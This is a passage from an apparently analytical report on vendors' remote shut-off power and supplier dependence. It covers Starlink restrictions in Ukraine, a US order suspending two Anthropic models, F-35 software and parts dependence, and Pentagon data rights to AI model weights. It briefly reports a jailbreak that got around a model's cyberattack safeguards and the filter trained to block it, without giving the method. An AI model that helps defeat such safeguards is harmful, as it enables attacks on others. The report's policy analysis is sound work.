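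Ukraine and SpaceX therefore reversed the rule, so that from early February a terminal in Ukraine worked only if its owner had registered it and the Ukrainian authorities had put it on a whitelist. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains the procedure in *How to complete Starlink verification*. Military units registered through their own officers, businesses were to use a government website, and civilians had to visit public service centres, where Russian attacks on the power supply had caused long queues. Approval took up to 48 hours, and owners could not check whether a terminal was already on the list.

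SpaceX had blocked most of the Russian terminals by February 5, according to RBC-Ukraine. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Russian command had collapsed and assaults had stopped in many areas. He admitted that some Ukrainian troops had also lost service because they had not registered private terminals in time. Fedorov had reason to stress the success, but other evidence supports him. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* concludes that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on supply routes. Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to The Insider's *No connection*, although the timing alone cannot show how much of that gain came from the block. Russian forces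 tried to get around the block by pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals for them.

This was the clearest use of a shut-off for safety among the four cases. The customer asked for it, the targets had no right to the service, and an owner cut off by mistake could get back on the list within days.

Eight months later, on October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections when they flew faster than 160 kilometres an hour. Several operations failed. The limit dropped to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX had given no warning. A speed limit disables a drone in flight but leaves a stationary headquarters connected, so whoever set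 it could disrupt Ukraine's attacks without cutting off its whole command system.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order came from the White House. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) notes that one senior official said it did not come from the president. The Trump administration was in a dispute with President Zelensky at the time, and Meduza describes the limits as leverage. No reporting has identified a defect or misuse that would explain them, and the changing limit fits political pressure better than a safety measure. At the end of the month, Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, expected no quick solution.

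### The order to withdraw two Claude models

In June 2026 a US government order had also cut off customers in the United States. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

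Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept working.

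#### What the two sides said about the danger

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the competing accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the product. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

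Anthropic later tested that claim on older and weaker models, including some from competitors. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted its product back on sale. But its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to repeat, whereas the Commerce Department's letter gave no technical details of the danger.

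#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rule-making. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

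Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two provisions the letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second provision fits poorly with a rule that also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian office worker.

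The government would have a harder time showing that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

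The government's best reply is that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers it more plausible that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That argument would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

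Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Both legal commentaries treat model weights as the clearest case of controlled technology, so the government's authority is strongest over a vendor that delivers a copy of the model. But an order to that vendor would not stop a copy already running on a customer's isolated network. The government can stop a hosted model within hours, although its legal authority to do so is much more doubtful.

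#### Who lost access, and what defenders did

Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many were using it to look for flaws in their own software and had to stop. On June 14, more than a hundred security and technology executives wrote to the administration, saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push security teams towards less transparent workarounds.

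Infrastructure operators were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, after two weeks without it. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the model's licence requirement. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions, and Anthropic described them as organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Security teams in allied countries also lost capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when the controls ended on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to switch it back on.

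In the meantime, defenders could use Anthropic's earlier models or those of its competitors, which in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws. Some specialists in industrial control systems thought the loss mattered little. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint argued in BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) that people had focused too narrowly on finding new flaws and that ordinary language models could take over much of a security team's routine work.

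The damage was also limited because the models were only three days old. Few customers can have built either into a system that had to run every night. If the order had covered a model that ranked alarms in dozens of control rooms, the utilities would have found out that evening whether their staff could work without it.

The stated purpose of the order was safety, and a government should be able to act against a model that gives attackers a serious new weapon. Several facts suggest that politics also played a part. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. No other agency formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told Congress that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026).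 To get its models back, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future releases, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Those promises may improve safety, but the government obtained them by shutting down a product on evidence that it never published.

### When an outside off switch is worth the risk

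A vendor most needs the power to stop a system when the customer is misusing it or when someone else has taken the customer's equipment. Unit 8200 would not have enforced Microsoft's terms against itself, and Ukraine could not switch off a terminal held by Russian troops, so in each case only the vendor could act.

The risk of theft is only a limited reason for vendors to have a remote shut-off power, because shut-off does almost nothing about the most serious kind of theft, the copying of a model's weights. A vendor can close a stolen account or block a stolen terminal because both need its servers. But a thief who copies the weights can run them on an isolated machine that the vendor's commands cannot reach, and can remove any licence check in the surrounding software.

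When a system has a dangerous defect, the customer usually wants it stopped as much as the vendor does. If the alarm vendor discovers that its model hides overloads, it can call the control room, and the supervisor can turn the tool off while continuing to monitor the grid. The vendor needs its own remote shut-off only if it can't reach the customer in time, or if the defect endangers other people and the customer refuses to stop using the system.

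The first objection to a remote shut-off switch is that a vendor will cut off legitimate users by mistake if it cannot tell them apart from the people it wants to stop. Ukrainian soldiers lost their links in February because the whitelist did not yet include them, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. Microsoft avoided this problem because it could identify the right accounts.

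The power to shut off a system remotely also attracts people who want to use it for their own ends. SpaceX's detailed control over terminals helped Ukraine in February but hurt it in October, when the pressure came from Washington. An attacker who broke into an inverter maker's servers would gain the same control over its inverters as the maker has. A vendor's promises offer little protection in either case, since a government can override them and an attacker can ignore them. A system that no outsider can stop is safer in this respect, but its vendor cannot shut it off if the customer misuses it.

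The harm from a sudden loss of service depends on what the customer is doing at the time, which the vendor rarely knows. An army can move stored recordings to another company's servers over several weeks, but it can't land a drone that has just lost its link over enemy territory. In a dispute over unpaid bills or forbidden uses, an alarm vendor can give a utility a month's notice and close the account at noon on a quiet weekday. If attackers have taken over the account and are using it to hide alarms, the vendor has to close it immediately, and the utility's supervisor needs to have practised working from the raw alarm list.

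## The F-35 and dependence on the supplier for software upkeep

A supplier can also take away much of a system's value by ending its upkeep, without sending it any command. The F-35, an American stealth fighter, is one example. Lockheed Martin builds it for the United States and its allies, and the F-35 Joint Program Office, a Pentagon office in Washington, manages development and support for every country that flies it. If that support stopped, an allied air force could still fly its jets the next day, but it would no longer receive new software, threat data or parts from outside.

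### What the jet needs after delivery

The F-35's core software, which has more than eight million lines of code, combines sensor readings, runs the electronic warfare equipment and controls the weapons. Lockheed Martin supplies new releases under contract to the program office. A customer could fly for years on an old release, but it would be unable to fix any faults or use weapons that need a newer release.

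Releases can take years even when the allies are on good terms. In 2013 Britain expected to have all of Block 4, a large package of upgrades, by 2022. The program office has since moved the date to 2033, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. Software problems in a preparatory upgrade also held back otherwise finished aircraft for nine months.

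Mission data files list the radars and missiles that an F-35 may meet in an area and describe how to recognise them. TWZ's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine’s F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* reports that American F-35s on patrol near Russia met a missile system that their data did not cover. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing, knew from intelligence that the system was an SA-20, but his jet could not identify it. He suspected that the Russians were using a wartime radar mode that nobody had seen before. Specialists updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, and NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system.

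The third need is a computer network called ALIS, which the program office is replacing with a newer one, ODIN. Crews use ALIS to plan maintenance, order parts and load software and mission data. It has worked badly enough that the US services kept separate records, and British engineers told the National Audit Office that it logged them out several times a day. Crews can evidently work around some of its failures, but they cannot order from the shared stock of parts without some link to the people who run it.

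Spare parts for the F-35 come from a global pool. The US government owns every part in it until a customer fits the part to an aircraft, including those stored at RAF Marham, the main British F-35 base. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed, so customers have to send them to approved facilities for repair. The pool is already too small. In fiscal year 2022, about 27 percent of American F-35s could not operate because they lacked parts, even though nobody was withholding any.

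| What the jet needs | Who produces it | Who can change it | When its absence would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core software | Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors | Lockheed Martin, under the program office; Israel can add its own software | Over years, or as soon as a serious fault appears |
| Mission data files | US and allied specialists, at laboratories in the United States | The same specialists, under US rules | When an enemy changes its radars or the jet moves to a new area |
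| Logistics network | Lockheed Martin and the program office | The same two; some customers filter the data they share | When crews next need to order a part or load new data |
| Spare parts | Factories in several countries, with many parts made only in the United States | The program office, which manages the pool and its priorities | At once for a jet awaiting a part; for the others, when something breaks |

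### The kill switch and the "jailbreak"

In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine, and newspapers across Europe asked whether Washington could also switch off the F-35s it had sold. The F-35 program office replied on March 18 that "there is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* calls the claim of a kill switch a "false narrative" and relies largely on statements by customers. Switzerland's defence ministry said the jets could not be blocked remotely. The Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft" and that Belgium had no indication that anyone could ground it from outside.

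Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, found no evidence of a kill switch and argued that Washington would not need one. They expect a fleet cut off from American parts, networks and data to become unusable quickly, although they do not estimate how long it would last. An air force could gain some time by stripping parts from some jets to keep others flying. The program office answered that its agreements give every operator the support it needs, but that support depends on Washington honouring the agreements.

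In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, with the support of other members, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of jets and parts it had already paid for. The case shows that the United States will exclude an ally, but it is little guide to how long a fleet already in service could keep operating after an exclusion, because Turkey had no F-35 squadrons at home.

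In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told a radio podcast that if a country stopped receiving updates and still wanted to upgrade, "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking would mean removing the maker's restrictions so that the country could change the software itself. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, notes that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and the Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to the source code, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026).

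The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) explains why a customer would struggle to change the jet's software without the supplier. The details of the jet's security are classified, so the article reasons from standard practice in military aircraft. The computers probably accept only software with a valid digital signature, so owning the jet does not let a customer change its code. Even a customer that understood the code would need the maker's development and test facilities to change it safely. A mistake could disrupt how the aircraft combines data from its sensors, and the pilot might discover this only in flight. The customer would also have to replace much of the American ground network that distributes updates.

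Even a successful jailbreak would not provide spare parts. It might prompt Washington to cut off parts and future upgrades, if it had not already done so, and Lockheed Martin could sue. In the same interview, Tuinman made the more modest claim that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters. That is plausible for a while, especially against an enemy that has not changed its radars, and his critics also expect the aircraft to lose capability gradually.

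### How much independence customers have obtained

Israel has negotiated the most freedom. Trevithick describes how it can install its own software, operate its jets outside the logistics network and carry out its own heavy maintenance. It still needs parts from abroad. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, a page from the US Air Force unit that runs the allied laboratories, also lists Israel among the countries that fund American help with mission data.

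Those laboratories are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Aviation Today (2023), Norway and Italy have shared one since June 2019, and Australia, Canada and Britain moved theirs from Lockheed Martin's Texas factory in February 2020. The Australian, Canadian and British laboratory has 40 British and 20 Australian military staff, who work with 30 Americans. A third laboratory, with 40 American staff, serves all the other customers. The allies pay the full cost, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States and reserves some tasks for American citizens.

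In the laboratory, simulators feed enemy radar signals into the same electronic warfare equipment that the jet carries, while engineers watch a copy of the cockpit display. Pilots later review recordings of their flights and report errors to the laboratory. An Italian team that began with one person in 2017 completed its own mission data file ahead of schedule. In *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, Aronson quotes the team's leader as saying the work would have taken much longer without American training.

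Italy and Britain can therefore decide what goes into their mission data files, but they have to prepare them on an American base. Britain has spent £51 million on its laboratory there and counts it towards "freedom of action", its policy of being able to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses. For mission data, that freedom depends on the United States continuing to admit British staff to the laboratory.

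Britain has less control over the weapons on its F-35s, even though it paid $2 billion in 2001 to become the program's only top-level foreign partner and has 38 people in the program office. It wanted the jets to carry two missiles by December 2024: the Meteor, for attacking distant aircraft, and the Spear 3, for attacking ground targets from a safe range. The National Audit Office reported in July 2025 that Britain expected neither missile to be in full service before the early 2030s.

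The Meteor was already in service and needed only to be fitted to the F-35, but the program office gave that work low priority and too few opportunities. A British defence minister told Parliament that the American-led office determined the timetable, UK Defence Journal reported. Much of the blame for the Spear 3's delay lies in Britain. The supplier performed poorly, partly because it lacked qualified staff, and the ministry had signed a contract that did not prioritise delivery. The missile also still needed a key American component, and the Block 4 delays affected the integration of both weapons.

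Lockheed Martin cites the integration of non-American weapons as proof that Britain can upgrade its jets independently. Britain uses its ASRAAM short-range missile on the F-35, so the claim has some basis, but the long delay in integrating the Meteor missile suggests that the program office decides when an upgrade happens. According to UK Defence Journal, the Ministry of Defence confirmed in May 2026 that it would buy StormBreaker, an American glide bomb that already works on the British version of the jet, as a stopgap until the Spear 3 arrives.

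Britain also accepted some of its dependence to save money. A jet's stealth wears off unless technicians check and repair it, and in 2016 the ministry approved a £151 million facility to do the checking in Britain by 2021. It then halted construction for three years to save £82 million in the short term, and now expects the facility in the 2030s. Meanwhile, it plans to send two jets a year to Italy. The main cause of slow maintenance on the British fleet was a shortage of British engineers, which was also a domestic failure.

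### The Pentagon's own dependence

The US government has more power over the F-35 than any of its allies has, but it depends on Lockheed Martin for much of the knowledge needed to repair the aircraft. American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. Auditors blame a shortage of parts, slow repairs, corrosion and late software, among other causes.

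The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has warned since 2014 about access to F-35 technical data, the information that military maintainers need to repair the aircraft themselves. That year it advised the Pentagon to establish which data it had rights to and which it still needed. The Pentagon agreed, but had not fully done so by 2026. Program officials said in 2023 that the price of the data and long negotiations with vendors had kept many maintenance projects from starting. In 2025, GAO found that military maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without a contractor because they lacked the data.

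The Pentagon has been slow to decide how much of this work to take over. A 2021 analysis recommended that it keep relying on contractors for sustainment, which includes the repairs, supplies and updates that keep a system usable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the military services and foreign partners disagreed about this advice, and that nobody had acted on it by 2023. That year GAO urged the Pentagon to decide which tasks the government should handle and what data those tasks required.

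In June 2025 the program office began a new plan that needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had intended to spend through fiscal year 2031. It aims to have jets ready for at least one mission 80 percent of the time by 2030. The money would pay for parts and faster repairs, but GAO found that the plan does not solve the old problem of access to technical data. The Pentagon also wants the Air Force and Navy to take over the supply of parts from industry, in October 2028 at the earliest. It needs a complete inventory first, because it does not know how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are.

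F-35 program officials told auditors that Lockheed Martin has "a lot of leverage" when they negotiate performance targets. Between 2020 and 2023, the program office paid the company more than $114 million in bonuses tied to readiness and supply, although both generally stagnated or got worse. The targets were far below what the services needed, and the contract allowed adjustments for delays outside the company's control. The Pentagon owns its jets and pays for most of the program, but it lacks a strong bargaining position because nobody else can do the work.

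### Jammers on Ukraine's F-16s

The older F-16 fighters that European countries gave Ukraine need upkeep that keeps pace with changes in enemy radar. A radar jammer compares incoming signals with a stored library to choose a response. Radar crews change frequencies and operating modes to avoid recognition, and a jammer with an old library may then respond badly or not at all.

Before Ukraine received its first F-16s in August 2024, the US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron prepared the jets' equipment for Russian radars. The work was difficult at first because the United States did not own the system, which the Air Force has not named. Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum* describes how the squadron used Danish and Norwegian data to understand the system in two weeks, then sent staff to a partner country's laboratory to develop and test the new files. Ukraine was to send back information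 from combat, which the squadron seldom gets from foreign customers.

This is the Air Force's own account of its success, but it suggests that a capable team can take over equipment it did not build if the owners share their data and a laboratory. Few countries have such a team. In November 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* still assumed that Americans did the reprogramming and said it was unclear whether Ukraine or a European air force could do the work instead.

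The United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing on March 3, 2025, and resumed them on March 11, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*. A Forbes analyst wrote that the suspension included support for the F-16s' jammers. RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) repeats the claim without official confirmation. It also reports that F-16s helped repel a large Russian attack on March 7, so the jets kept flying even if the support did stop. An eight-day gap would make a jammer less effective only if the Russians changed their signals in that time, and a pilot might not know that they had.

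### Testing the case for central control

Supporters of central control can argue that one tested configuration is safer than a different one for each customer. If every air force changed its own software, the program office would have to check each new weapon against every version, and allied jets might no longer be able to share data or parts. However, program officials told GAO that several configurations are already in service and that each needs different parts and maintenance. A common release also makes customers wait for changes that others have requested. The partners kept adding requests to Block 4, which helped to delay it for everyone.

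Centralized work on mission data has a better record. The solution to Colonel Andrle's problem also helped other NATO aircraft, and by 2022 the wing at Eglin was handling data or reprogramming for more than 70 systems in over 40 countries. A country working alone would see fewer enemy signals and have to pay for its own laboratory. These benefits come from sharing data, though, and do not require a ban on testing abroad.

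Security is a good reason for Washington to guard the stealth design, the threat data and the keys that sign software, because an enemy who had them could learn how to find or deceive the jet. But security does not explain why American maintainers lack instructions for repairing corrosion on aircraft they already handle every day. Officials told the auditors that the obstacles were price and slow negotiations.

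Sharing costs is an advantage for smaller customers. Britain pays about 4.6 percent of the programme's common costs, and British companies have won contracts worth twice what the government has spent. But customers also share parts shortages, and the fleet has grown faster than the pool of parts. When British jets joined a carrier deployment in April 2025, they received higher priority, and their availability rose above the worldwide average for their type. The ministry had to accept a greater risk of shortages for the aircraft that stayed at home.

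The record supports sharing threat data and protecting signing keys, but it offers much less support for giving a supplier a monopoly on repair information or letting one office decide when a partner can use its own missile.

### What carries over to AI models

Like an F-35, an AI model on a customer's isolated network can lose value without updates from its supplier. If the alarm vendor stops sending updates, control room staff will notice no difference on the first day, but the model will become less reliable as engineers change the grid. Safeguards also become less effective over time because attackers look for ways around them, much as radar crews look for signals that a jammer won't recognise. A customer with its own isolated copy would have to wait for the vendor to send a new filter like the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5.

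Like a mission data file, the alarm system's equipment list describes the system's surroundings, changes often and is separate from the core software. A utility that can edit and test this list on its own premises is in a better position than Britain, whose staff have to go to Florida to work on theirs. The utility can also measure any decline in the model's performance by running it each month on recent alarms that operators have ranked themselves.

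When support ends, a hosted model stops working at once because the vendor's servers no longer respond, so the F-35's gradual decline is a poor guide to that form of delivery. The shortage of parts also has no equivalent for the model itself, since weights do not wear out and a customer that holds them can make a spare copy in minutes. The computers that run them will still need repairs.

Customers can usually replace an AI model much faster than a fighter jet. The Department of War gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and "vast investment" to build a credible force without the F-35.

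## Technical data rights, from repair manuals to model weights

Military mechanics can lack the instructions to repair corrosion on an F-35 their government owns, because buying an aircraft does not include the right to its maker's drawings, repair procedures or software. The government needs separate licences for those, known as technical data rights, which set out how it may use, change and share a contractor's information. These rights also affect whether the Pentagon can alter an AI model it has paid for, or hire another company to maintain it.

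The contractor normally still owns the information it created, even under the broadest licence, according to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), a manual for the officials who plan and negotiate these purchases.

### How funding determines the licence

When a company develops something specially for the military, the default licence depends on who paid for the development. Suppose a contractor designs a field radio. If the Pentagon paid for all the work, it receives unlimited rights and may give the drawings to anyone, for any purpose. If both sides paid, the Pentagon receives government purpose rights. It may give the drawings to a rival company that builds or repairs radios for the armed forces, but the rival may not use them to make radios for airlines. If the contractor paid for everything, the Pentagon receives limited rights in the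 drawings and restricted rights in the software. Its own staff may use both, but it normally cannot show them to a rival.

The funding test does not apply to products that a company also sells to the public. For commercial software, the Pentagon generally accepts the vendor's ordinary licence. For any product, the two sides can replace the default with a specially negotiated licence.

| Licence | When it is the default | What the government may do itself | What it may share |
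|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Anything | Anything, with anyone |
| Government purpose | Both sides paid | Anything | Anything needed for government work; the licence normally becomes unlimited after five years |
| Limited (technical data) | The contractor paid for everything | Use and copy the data, but not manufacture from it | Very little, with exceptions such as emergency repairs |
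| Restricted (software) | The contractor paid for everything | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it | Very little, with similar exceptions |
| Commercial | The product is on general sale | For software, whatever the vendor's usual licence allows | The same |
| Specially negotiated | Never; both sides must agree to it | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree |

Under one exception to the funding test, the Pentagon may require unlimited rights in the data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training on noncommercial products, even if the contractor paid for all the development. The exception leaves out detailed manufacturing or process data, which describes the steps and conditions for making a part. It would normally cover instructions for replacing the radio's circuit board but not the factory's method for coating the board. Restoring a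 damaged coating in the field repeats part of the manufacturing process, so the contractor can refuse unlimited rights in the information a technician needs for that repair.

The Pentagon may also require unlimited rights in data on a part's "form, fit and function". This data describes the part's size, connections and performance well enough for another company to design a replacement, but that company has to work out how to make it.

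Officials are supposed to apply the funding test to the smallest part of a system they can practically separate. If the Pentagon paid for the radio's antenna and the contractor paid for its amplifier, a rival that wins the repair contract could receive full drawings of the antenna and nothing on the amplifier.

Contractors often charge part of their general research to the government as an indirect cost, spread across many contracts. The Department of Defense warns that only direct charges count as government funding in the data rights test, so it can reimburse a company for research and still receive only limited or restricted rights in the result.

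### Rights to files that the government does not have

The government can hold unlimited rights in a file without having a copy of it. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract lists for delivery, even if the Pentagon paid for all the development. *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data and Associated Data*, the law firm Burr & Forman's advice to contractors, explains that contracting officers have often mistakenly believed that the standard clauses defining the government's rights also required delivery, and so left the data off the list.

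In the radio example, the Pentagon might order a thousand radios and a user manual. Ten years later, it wants another company to fix a fault in the software. The Pentagon has unlimited rights in the source code, but the only copy is on the contractor's computers, and the contractor can charge for preparing and delivering it. By then, the contractor may have dismissed the engineers who understood the code.

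The Pentagon is in a much better position to ask for technical data while several companies are still competing for the original contract. Once it has fielded a system, it may have to pay the supplier's price or replace the system. The guidebook distinguishes this vendor lock from a deliberate decision to rely on one supplier. In a locked programme, officials discover too late that they never obtained the data they need to switch suppliers.

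### Two decades of audits

GAO described the same problem in a July 2006 audit, which Trope quotes at length. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at government depots so that it could keep them flying in a national emergency. But it lacked the necessary data rights, and some of the main contractor's smaller suppliers declined to provide the data. GAO found similar limits on the F-22 fighter, the C-130J transport, a radar aircraft and the armoured Humvee. The Army and Air Force had to change their plans for doing more repairs themselves, finding new manufacturers or inviting competing offers for spare parts.

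GAO blamed decisions that officials had made years earlier, when they first bought the systems. Pentagon policy did not require programme managers to work out what data they would need over the life of a weapon, and recent reforms had encouraged them to acquire less data. The Pentagon once tried to acquire rights to all technical data, then assumed that it needed almost none because it would buy more commercial products. It now tells officials to identify what each programme needs and negotiate for that.

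In such negotiations, an official who cannot estimate what a repair manual is worth has little basis for rejecting the contractor's price. In 2019 the Pentagon created a group of specialists, the IP Cadre, to help. GAO reviewed the group in 2021 and reported that the department still lacked enough expertise in financial analysis and in valuing intellectual property. Tranquilli and Williams, two members of GAO's staff, later wrote that the Pentagon often fails to acquire the intellectual property it needs to operate and maintain its weapons, and that costs can surge as a result. They noted that the Pentagon planned to fund five positions in the group's central office for a limited period, which is very few for a department with thousands of contracts.

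GAO's 2026 audit of the F-35 shows that the problem has persisted after these reforms. Many of the failures described in the audits happened because officials did not ask for data, asked too late or could not agree on a price, so the audits do not prove that the law gives contractors too much protection. Changing the default licence would do little for a programme that never ordered the data.

### Model weights in the Pentagon's AI guidance

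On August 25, 2025, the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a 15-page supplement to the guidebook. It applies the lessons from aircraft to AI and lists "Sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock" among the possible aims of a programme. Other aims are retraining models on new data, letting the government or outside partners modify a system, and moving it to another platform or to an ally. Another is protecting technology that companies developed with their own money, which can conflict with all the others.

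The supplement treats "model data" as a separate category, which covers a trained model's weights and other parameters. It says these determine the ability to maintain and retrain a model and the "ability to modify the model's behavior." A programme that expects to retrain or transfer a model should therefore plan how to get rights to the weights, the training data and the supporting documents. This planning matters more for a model than for much conventional equipment, because a mechanic can learn something about a radio by taking it apart, but someone who can only query a model cannot directly change its weights.

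Trope, a lawyer who advises on defence contracts, counts nine references to retraining in the supplement and points out a gap in the first. It begins with the words "if the program will retrain models" and does not specify who will do the work. The answer determines what the Pentagon has to buy:

- If the vendor retrains the model, the Pentagon may need only a contract that obliges it to do so at an agreed price and speed. It can manage without the weights, but it still depends on the vendor.
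- If government engineers do it, they need a copy of the weights and a licence to change them.
- If another company does it, the Pentagon also needs permission to give the weights to that company, which may compete with the vendor.

The third arrangement does the most to prevent vendor lock, but vendors have the strongest reasons to refuse it, because a rival that received the weights would have most of what makes the model valuable. Trope notes that AI companies commonly protect their models by letting customers use them without seeing inside. A company may charge a high price to make an exception, or decide not to bid.

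Trope also takes the phrase about modifying behaviour as a possible sign that the Pentagon mainly wants to put models to new uses, perhaps including uses that the vendor's contract forbids. It could, for example, retrain a model supplied for aerial reconnaissance to choose targets for an armed drone. The text is weak evidence of this motive, because the line just before that phrase refers to the ability to maintain models. The vendor's concern is still reasonable, because an engineer with the weights and a suitable toolkit can either maintain a model or repurpose it.

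The supplement advises officials to explain to vendors why they want each right and to describe the intended uses. That could prevent many disputes, but some military plans are secret. Trope observes that a company may need more than a year to obtain a security clearance, and the competition for the contract may be over by then. An official could then negotiate a licence to retrain a model without the vendor knowing what the retraining is for.

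### How the Pentagon can pay for a model and get no weights

If the Pentagon buys a model as a service on the vendor's servers, it usually gets no copy of the weights. The funding test then gives the government no usable rights, because it has not paid to develop the base model and the weights are not on any delivery list. To retrain the model, it would need a contract that let its engineers connect to the vendor's system or required the vendor to do the work. The supplement mentions that service contracts "may add complexity". That understates the problem for a programme meant to avoid vendor lock, since the government's access can end when the contract does.

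The Pentagon may also lack data rights if it uses an "other transaction" agreement. Congress allows these agreements outside the standard procurement rules, partly to attract technology companies that find those rules burdensome. Anthropic's two-year prototype agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was one. The standard data rights clauses do not apply automatically, so the government gets only the rights written into the agreement. If the agreement does not cover model weights, the Pentagon cannot claim rights to them on the basis that it paid for them.

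Such an omission can also weaken its position in later contracts. According to the Department of Defense, money spent under an agreement outside the standard rules does not count as government funding when officials later apply the funding test. Suppose the Pentagon spends $20 million on a prototype under such an agreement and then buys the finished system under a standard contract. Unless the first agreement secured its rights, the contractor can argue that the $20 million does not count and offer only restricted rights in the software, instead of the licence that government funding normally brings.

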